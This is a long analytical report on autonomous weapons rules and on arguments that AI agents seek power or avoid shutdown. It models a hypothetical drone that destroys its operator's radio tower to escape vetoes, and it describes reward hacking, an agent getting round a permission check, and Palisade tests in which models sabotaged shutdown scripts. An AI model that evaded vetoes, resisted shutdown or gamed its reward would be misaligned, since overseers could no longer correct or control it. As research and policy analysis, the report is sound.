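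Homing missiles go astray in other ways. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a HARM at an air-defence radar in Yugoslavia. The missile hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria, without killing anyone.

Where people use a weapon can matter more than how good it is. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 5 tanks and 200 other vehicles, it would pick out about five tanks and two other vehicles. In an area with 1 tank and 1,000 other vehicles, it would pick out the tank and about ten others. The share of wrong targets rises from three in ten to nine in ten because the operator chose a different area, while the software and its objective stayed the same.

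The situation can also change after the pilot has marked a tank and the link has failed. The tank's crew may climb out to surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside it. A tracker that follows a patch of the image can't detect either event. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. With these weapons, people have to do nearly all of that before launch.

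Better target recognition, a smaller search area and a shorter search would reduce such errors. But they would do little about a weapon that had acquired an aim of its own, so it matters whether the rules for these weapons address errors, aims or both.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced the technology is. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is the one given above. A supervised autonomous weapon has an operator on the loop, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

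Certain fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous, as do missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen target when it switches on. Under these definitions, a HARM fired at one known radar is semi-autonomous and a Harpy is autonomous. A drone that finishes its attack without a link is also semi-autonomous, because the pilot marked the target. The 2012 version of the directive said that an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that lost its link was not to select new targets by itself.

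Some weapons fit several categories of autonomy, depending on the mode in which soldiers run them. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system for shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, whose best-known American version is a land-based Phalanx. It seems right for the category to change with the mode, since the weapon's independence changes too, though the article treats this as a sign that the definitions are imprecise. The difficulty comes in procurement, where officials have to classify the weapon before anyone has chosen a mode.

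According to Lawfare, the directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of weapon and only identifies which systems need an extra review. Senior officials review these systems before formal development and again before fielding, examining testing, safeguards and legality. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive most of these review requirements when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, and that fire only at objects, need no senior review, so Phalanx is exempt.

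Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 review did not apply to any semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people, and that this effectively permitted them. His objection is strongest for missiles that find their target after launch. Their classification as semi-autonomous depends on crews following the right tactics, and crews may fail to do so under fire, long after officials have decided that the weapon needs no senior review.

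Reviewers require a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" has no single meaning for all weapons, and that judgment does not require manual control. It can consist of an informed decision about when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who launches a Harpy at an area that contains only military radars could therefore meet this requirement without seeing the target.

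Gubrud approved of the way the American definition avoids arguments about free will, since "autonomous" means only that the machine selects and engages targets without further help. According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the British Ministry of Defence in 2011 instead reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", whose individual actions might not be predictable. That definition is much closer to the question of what a machine pursues, but it excludes Phalanx and the Harpy, and a rule based on it would have regulated no weapon then in service.

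Directive 3000.09 comes nearest to limiting a weapon's goals in one of its design requirements. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator. This is very close to the definition of a task, which has stated limits and an end. The requirement still concerns conduct, and testers can check it by watching what the weapon does. That is probably enough for a gun with fixed limits, but a system that could recognise a test might stay within its area during the test and leave it in combat.

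The 2023 directive may change. In 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review its policy. That deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure.

### A doctrine in which AI initiates actions

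In April 2026 the US armed forces approved a new edition of their joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. They did not publish it, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

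The doctrine also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any, and it cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future. But the official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes older automation such as Phalanx, which selects and strikes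 targets by itself whenever a crew leaves it in automatic mode.

"Initiates actions" could mean moving a surveillance drone to look at a suspicious truck, which is a small part of the job. It could also mean firing at the truck, in which case the person monitoring the AI has to recognise a mistake and intervene before the shot lands. The sentence about priorities matters more for the machine's goals, since priorities determine which targets are worth attacking. It makes the commander responsible for those priorities but places no requirement on the software, which might rank targets by priorities it had learned elsewhere.

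The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems by fiscal year 2028.

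### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from its agreement with the Pentagon. It had provided the models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the armed forces used them in operations against Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. But in a public statement that February he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

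The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and left open who should set the limits.

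Anthropic argued mainly about reliability and the Pentagon about authority, and neither claimed that Claude might pursue a military aim of its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, came closer to that subject in a television interview in March, when he objected that the company's policy preferences were part of the model.

Michael's complaint raises a real difficulty. A model that refuses a lawful task has something in it that conflicts with the operator's aims and persists across tasks, and those are two marks of a strategic goal. But an open refusal does much less than a goal would, because it stops only one job and the operator knows to use another tool. It is more like a block that prevents a ship's gun from firing into its own mast. The comparison would fail if the model accepted the job and then quietly chose poor targets, because it would be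 steering the result. A military buyer therefore has good reason to ask whether a supplier's limits can show up only as open refusals.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, written after the first meeting, described a strong sense of confusion about what the participants were discussing. A group of government experts did not agree on a description until September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states supported the text.

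The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had circulated a draft in June. The draft, as quoted in Sari (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. Some delegations had worried that the word "identify" would narrow the scope, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Phalanx, for example, tests speed and heading, and a government could claim that this does not amount to identifying a target.

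Just before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch stated how the group understood the description, according to a United Nations transcript. Whether a system is covered depends on what it is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function and did not adopt them. A weapon falls outside the description if it attacks a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects targets within it, the weapon is covered. On that reading, the Harpy is covered, while a HARM fired at one known radar probably isn't.

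Capability is a sensible basis for arms control, because inspectors can test it and a government can easily deny a purpose. But a description based on capability leaves out a machine's goals, so a gun that follows three numerical limits and a language model with plans of its own would fall into the same category.

Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked during the talks whether people could exercise this indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they could not, a Harpy would be unlawful however carefully its crew chose the area. According to the final report, control and human judgement are necessary to comply with international law. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control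 of a weapon in every phase of its use.

The final text is weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for late changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In a paper for the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had linked those last four properties to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An engineer would also need them to find out what goals a complex system is pursuing. The text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, as In den Bosch described it a week later in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An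 army could meet that requirement from test results alone, without knowing how the weapon reaches its decisions.

### Whether to write a treaty

The experts' text is not binding. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 states voted in favour, 9 abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The result overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 belong to the CCW, which is a majority of its members.

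The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, a periodic meeting that sets the treaty's future work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the outcome doesn't restrict any weapon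 in the meantime.

Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law is enough. Russia holds that the laws of war already apply in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also opposes new binding rules and, according to Løvold, prefers voluntary guidelines. Their case is reasonable for the weapons now in service. For example, a commander who sent a Harpy over a city full of civilian radars would break the law even without a new treaty.

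Austria answers that without common rules each country will interpret the law for itself. One army could then take "human control" to mean that a person approves each shot, and another that a person chose a map square two hours earlier. Other treaty supporters see a gap in accountability, which In den Bosch described to bdnews24 (2026) by saying that the laws of war place duties on states and individuals but none on machines. These arguments become stronger as machines make choices that their commanders could not have foreseen, since a court may struggle to blame a commander for those choices.

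Campaigners want meaningful human control over each use of force, a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgment. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the November mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies are already using such weapons while governments talk.

The ICRC also regretted the outcome, and its proposals are more specific. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. The rest could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude bridges, which become military objectives only through how an army uses them, and that is hard for a machine to judge. The last two proposals limit engagements by restricting targets, and Phalanx could comply with both if it fired only at missiles.

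The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could also cover machines that pursue their own ends, since these would often surprise their operators. A government could then withdraw such a machine without proving anything about its goals. But a predictable system may still have aims of its own. It might behave exactly as expected for years because its aim happened to produce the same strikes as its orders, and the difference would appear only when the two required different actions, perhaps on the day of a ceasefire.

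### Changing the mission from inside

One provision would deal with a system's goals more directly. After the September report, France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters, the settings that define the job, such as target types, area and duration. Limits on these settings are of little use if the system can change them. The experts had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit all three, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

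If an army trained a drone to destroy as many enemy vehicles as possible and the drone found none in its area, widening the search would improve its score. A Harpy can't do this because no part of the weapon can change the area its crew entered. To prevent it in a drone with a planning model, engineers would have to store the area in a component that the planner can't alter, and a rule of the kind France mentioned would require them to. The rule would stop the planner from enlarging its own search area, but wouldn't show whether the planner "wanted" a larger one in any sense.

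Türkiye's statement shows how much such a rule would depend on its wording. Türkiye insisted that the text leaves room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". An operator would want a drone to protect itself by swerving away from gunfire so that it can complete its strike. But the same function would be dangerous if the drone treated a recall order as a threat to the mission. The wording would rule that out only if the authorised parameters included obeying a recall.

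## Why carrying out a task might produce further goals

A drone that widened its own search area, or evaded a recall order so that it could finish its strike, would be doing something nobody had told it to do in order to complete its mission. Since the 2000s, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such behaviour doesn't require a malfunction, because competently pursuing almost any objective leads to it.

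### The argument step by step

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that giving a system a harmless goal is therefore not enough to make it safe.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the claim in the form most later writers discuss. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, so people can't assume that an intelligent machine will share their aims. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate results would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include surviving, keeping the same goals,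 reasoning better, improving technology and gaining resources.

Applied to a system with a job to do, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system selects actions by their expected effect on an objective.
2. Some states, such as being switched on, help with most objectives.
3. The system can recognise those states and has actions that lead to them.
4. So it will tend to seek those states, although nobody asked it to.

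An AI agent that manages a patient's insulin can't keep glucose in range once somebody has switched it off. If it can work that out, it has a reason to stay on, even without an instinct for survival. This argument describes only a tendency, and most of the dispute is about how strong that tendency is and what would outweigh it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to count the objectives that favour staying switched on. They modelled an agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each. Models of this kind usually treat shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave.

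Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and the agent does best by ending up in the state worth 3. That state is "off" in two of the six assignments, so staying on is better in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, "off" would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

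The general result concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. It applies to any reward function, the rule that gives each state its reward. When those rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least as many of the shuffled versions as accepting it is. In Pac-Man, for example, most scoring rules would favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's own.

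The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

In this formula, *s* is the agent's current state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. *V*\* is the total reward the best policy could collect from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that lets the agent settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

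Turner and colleagues' proof covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to hold in those cases too. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others.

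Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how the states are divided. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example with two rooms, splitting "off" into ten such states gives twelve resting places, and "off" is now best in ten assignments out of twelve, even though the agent there still does nothing outside its own circuits. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all ten states alike, but that would mean counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do about shutdown.

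This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the theorem describes a large collection of possible objectives and a particular machine has only one. Hospitals and armed forces also know roughly what objective they have set, so they can ask directly whether it favours evading the operator.

### A drone and its operator's veto

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing at the US Air Force, told a London conference a story about a drone. According to PolitiFact, the drone in the story had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final instruction. Training had reinforced that destroying the sites was preferred, so the drone responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

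No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a 2 June notice from the hosts, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which says that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see the problem.

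The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but it is specific enough to model. Suppose the drone earns *v* points for each target it destroys. The operator vetoes an attack with probability *p*, and a vetoed attack earns nothing. Escaping the veto, for instance by destroying the tower, uses time and ammunition worth *c* points.

- Obeying earns *v*(1 − *p*) on average.
- Escaping earns *v* − *c*.
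- Escaping therefore pays when *pv* is greater than *c*.

With *v* = 10, *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, the drone earns an average of 7 points if it obeys and 9 if it escapes. The veto lowers its average score by 3 points, and it can avoid that loss by giving up 1 point.

Training the drone not to kill the operator raises the penalty for that one route. If killing the operator carried a penalty of 100 points and destroying the tower still carried a penalty of 1, the escape with the lowest penalty would be as attractive as before. As Hamilton's tower illustrates, *c* is the lowest penalty among the routes that the designers have left open, including any they didn't think of.

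Suppose the designers instead give the drone *r* points whenever it obeys a veto. Obeying then earns *v*(1 − *p*) + *pr*, and escaping earns more only if *p*(*v* − *r*) is greater than *c*.

| Points for obeying a veto | Average for obeying | Average for escaping | What earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 9 | Escaping |
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | Escaping |
| 8 | 9.4 | 9 | Obeying |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9 | Obeying, whether or not a veto comes |
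| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | Obeying, and most of all when a veto comes |

Obeying a veto becomes better for the drone than escaping once obedience earns more than about 6.7 points. If it earns more than 10, a vetoed attack is worth more than a successful one, so the drone would gain by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, such as ambulances. At exactly 10, the drone gains nothing by making a veto more or less likely, and some proposed designs are meant to produce this indifference. But the reward has to match each target. If one site were worth 50 points and obeying a veto still earned 10, the drone would again clearly gain by escaping.

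The calculation changes if the drone can wait for a veto before deciding whether to destroy the tower. Once the operator has issued a veto, obeying earns *r* and destroying the tower earns *v* − *c*, so the probability of a veto no longer matters. If obeying earns nothing, a drone whose operator almost never issues a veto would have little reason to destroy the tower in advance, but it would gain 9 points by destroying it after a veto.

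Long missions also strengthen the incentive, because one escape can remove many vetoes. If the drone lost 50 points for destroying the tower and 3 points per target to vetoes, destroying the tower would lower its score on a mission with one target but raise it on a mission with 20, where it would otherwise lose 60 points to vetoes.

Hamilton's story also relies on an unstated rule that the drone may fire if it receives no message from the operator. If its weapons needed a positive signal from the operator, breaking the communication link would not allow it to fire. The drone would have to forge the signal or mislead the operator into sending it, which is probably harder.

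### The same sum for a mammogram reader

Suppose software that reads mammograms earns 10 points for every reading that stands, and a radiologist overrules 30% of them. Vetoes reduce its average by 3 points, to 7, as they do for the drone. But the software has no action it could take to avoid a veto. That would still be true if *p*, the probability of a veto, rose to 0.9 and the average fell to 1.

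The result would be different if a company retrained the software on whether radiologists accepted its readings. Radiologists might overrule very confident scores less often, and training would then push the software to give more confident scores, whether or not the image justified them. The software still wouldn't plan anything, but training would have shaped its scores to make radiologists less likely to overrule them.

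### Aims that come from training

The drone in these calculations compares scores while flying, but many AI systems never do this. Their developers use the reward only in training, to strengthen whatever behaviour earned it, and the finished system keeps the behaviour it learned. A drone could learn by trial and error to attack its operator only if the simulator included an operator it could attack and the drone happened to try. A drone that plans ahead could work out the same attack without having tried it.

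Reward misspecification occurs when developers reward something other than what they want. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded an agent for a low number of recorded complications might get one that left complications out of the record.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. The system learns an aim other than the intended one because both earned the same reward in training, and the difference appears only in new conditions. Another agent in Thorstad's account learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was a step towards opening chests, but the agent came to pursue it as an end. It collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

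Goal misgeneralisation could bring a system closer to having a strategic goal than the drone's calculation does, because an aim learned in training stays in the software from one job to the next. The drone's reason to destroy the tower conflicts with the operator's aims, but it lasts only until the last missile site is gone. If an agent did better on its training tasks whenever it obtained more passwords, it might go on collecting passwords on jobs that don't require any.

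Thorstad doubts that these examples apply to more capable systems, because the agents in them were very simple and a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He tested this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so it can run trials. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would consider doing this, it refused and cited the harm.

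That answer is fair evidence that language models recognise limits an instruction leaves unstated. It is weaker evidence about how they act, because Thorstad's question described the atrocity outright. An agent halfway through a long job is more likely to come across small shortcuts, such as leaving a complication unrecorded, and nobody will be there to ask whether it would consider taking them.

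### Useful to have or worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that we can't infer that an agent will probably pursue something just because it would help the agent. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

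The milk example gives good reason to think an agent won't hoard resources, but less reason to think it won't avoid interruption. If somebody reached for the off switch while the agent was on its way back from the shop, stepping aside might well be the fastest way to deliver the milk. A short task removes many of the reasons to seek power, but the agent still has this reason to avoid being switched off.

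Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent with random desires. In a single choice between any two options, such as survival and destruction, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds that it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

The last bias resembles the theorem's counting. In a simple example, an agent can take prize *a* today and end the game, or wait and choose later among *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. If it cares only about the prize, there is a one-in-five chance that *a* is its favourite, so it will wait four times out of five. But having more choices later is different from surviving. Gallow's agent would often prefer a round of Russian roulette to a safe option that ended the game, because it would have a five-in-six chance of living to make further choices.

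The results differ partly because the agents can value different things. Gallow's agent can care about anything, including how it reached an outcome, and might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. In the theorem, rewards depend only on states. Hamilton's drone is closer to the theorem, because its score depends only on how many sites it destroys, not on how it destroys them. A language model whose training included human judgments of its conduct is closer to Gallow's agent.

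Random desires are also a poor model of a system built for a job. Gallow acknowledges this concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Knowing the drone's objective makes its incentive easier to calculate, but no smaller. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly treats human override as a loss for the agent, whatever its goal. According to the paper, this reasoning avoids Gallow's objection because it doesn't depend on how likely different goals are. The paper also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. For the drone, knowing that *pv* is positive doesn't establish that it exceeds *c*.

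Philosophers disagree even about goal preservation, the best-supported item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds that an agent will often have reason to keep its present desires, which would be a problem for an operator who wants to change its task. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

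Much of this criticism concerns catastrophe. Thorstad's main objection is that agents might seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as he is glad of his salary but wouldn't rob a bank. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the argument supports catastrophic conclusions about shutdown only with substantial extra assumptions. Much smaller failures matter to hospitals and armies. An agent that delays one alarm or disables one radio mast has already failed to keep to its task, and it could do either without seeking world domination.

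### When power can be compared

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Under some idealised assumptions, an agent that stays on can do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it were off. Its options when on therefore include its options when off. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a set of options that contains everything in the alternative set and more. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will give up something it values to get it.

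Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and then it can be impossible to say which choice gives an agent more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. The other path lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with two of the outcomes does better on the first path, where it can rule out the third and be certain of a good result, than on the second, where its chance is at most 4/5. An agent that is content with only one does better on the second path, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Neither path offers more power to both agents, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

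He concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may predict little in a world where even the strongest agents have rivals and seeking power is risky. Medical and military systems now work in such a world, where passwords, colleagues and enemies limit what they can do.

Evading a veto is a smaller matter, though, and close to the case in which Tarsney's comparison works. A drone that could receive the operator's refusal and still fire would keep every option it had before and gain the option of overriding the veto. Destroying the tower is slightly different, because the drone would also lose whatever the operator knew about the target. That loss matters only if the drone's score depends on such knowledge, for example because it loses points for civilian deaths.

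### Language models and maximising

The arguments so far mostly treat a system as a maximiser, which compares its options and takes the one with the highest expected score. Language models don't obviously work like this. Developers first train them to predict text and then adjust them towards replies that people approve of. Nothing in that process requires the finished model to score possible futures. Tarsney admits that treating a system as a maximiser is a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of a common defence of it, that enough optimisation turns any agent into a maximiser.

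Turner and Tadepalli reply in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by extending the theorem from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, whose choices somebody can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. If most of the possible outcomes require staying on, most settings will lead the agent to stay on, even if it chooses imperfectly. A language model that follows written instructions seems to be retargetable, with the instruction as the setting. But the result is still about many possible settings, so like the original theorem, it is a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do under any single one.

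A more practical reply concerns the software around the model. As Tarsney notes, language models are not particularly agentic by themselves, but a developer can build one into a larger system. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and other software carries it out and feeds the results back to the model. The argument requires only that the system as a whole favour steps that bring the objective closer, even if it doesn't find the best step. For example, an agent meets this requirement if it notices that a permission check is blocking its work and looks for a way round it.

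Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the view that current language models are already full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, but the argument doesn't depend on this view. They also grant that the strength of convergence arguments is unsettled, and compare AI systems to states that seek power without destroying every rival.

Training may also make evasion less likely by giving a language model a reluctance to deceive or disable its operator, whatever it would gain. Tarsney allows for such aversions and accepts that, if agents can have them, no instrumental goal is certain to attract every agent. In the drone's formula, this reluctance adds to *c*. If it were worth 20 points, the drone would not break the link to save 3. Training produces this number without any engineer setting it, and it could be large in familiar situations and small in strange ones, so an operator can only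 estimate it from tests and experience in use.

### Where the argument applies

A medical or military system has a reason to evade its operator only if four conditions hold. It must choose actions for their effects beyond the next output. Intervention by the operator must reduce its expected score or interfere with an aim it learned in training. The system must be able to take some action that changes whether the operator intervenes or whether the intervention works, and it must be able to predict that effect or have learned it. Finally, the gain from evasion must outweigh the disadvantages, including any learned reluctance, which is more likely when the task is longer.

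| System | Effects it takes into account | Its influence over intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | None beyond the current score | None, with ordinary training |
| Phalanx | Where its bullets will go | None |
| Harpy | Its flight to a radar | None, since nobody can recall it |
| UpDoc's dose calculation | None, as it follows fixed rules | None that it can choose |
| An insulin agent that plans and decides when to call a nurse | The patient's glucose over hours or days | It can delay the call |
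| A language model directing drones by radio | The course of a mission | It may control the radios or what the operator sees |

The last two rows, both hypothetical systems, are the only ones in the table to which the argument clearly applies. Keeping glucose between two values is about as narrow as a medical task can be, but the argument still applies to the insulin agent because the agent also controls the alarm. If a fixed rule called the nurse and the agent could affect neither the rule nor the readings it used, the agent would lose its easiest way of avoiding a handover.

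When a system's job is to provide information, it can be hard to prevent it from influencing its operator. The agent that proposes courses of action to a commander could make a veto less likely by leaving out a risk, because the commander relies partly on the agent's description of a plan when deciding whether to reject it. The agent could do this even though it can't fire a weapon or cut a cable.

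## What tests and incidents show about agents exceeding their tasks

Since 2025, researchers have tested language-model agents in situations where breaking a limit would help the agents finish a task. In July 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke limits outside any simulation, and some acted against real organisations.

An agent may exceed its task because it misread its instructions. It may also have understood them but crossed a limit to pursue an instrumental goal that helped with the task. Or it may have a strategic goal that the task gave it a chance to pursue. The conduct can look the same in every case, so researchers have to change the situation and see whether the conduct stops.

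| Change to the situation | Misread instruction | Instrumental goal | Strategic goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions state plainly which order comes first | The conduct stops | It stops if the agent gives that order more weight than the task | It may continue |
| The conduct no longer helps with the task | It may continue | It stops | It continues |
| The agent gets a different task | It depends on the new wording | It returns only where it helps | It continues towards the same end |

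Researchers can also look for clues in the agent's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, but the text may omit or misstate what led to the action.

### Shutdown in the middle of a job

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the script, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

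Palisade then made the order more emphatic, in one version telling the models that allowing the shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell, but that o3 still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown and Grok 4, a model from xAI, resisted 97% of the time, up from 93%. The rise is small, but a model that had merely misunderstood the earlier order should have resisted much less. Grok 4 was an extreme case, however, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

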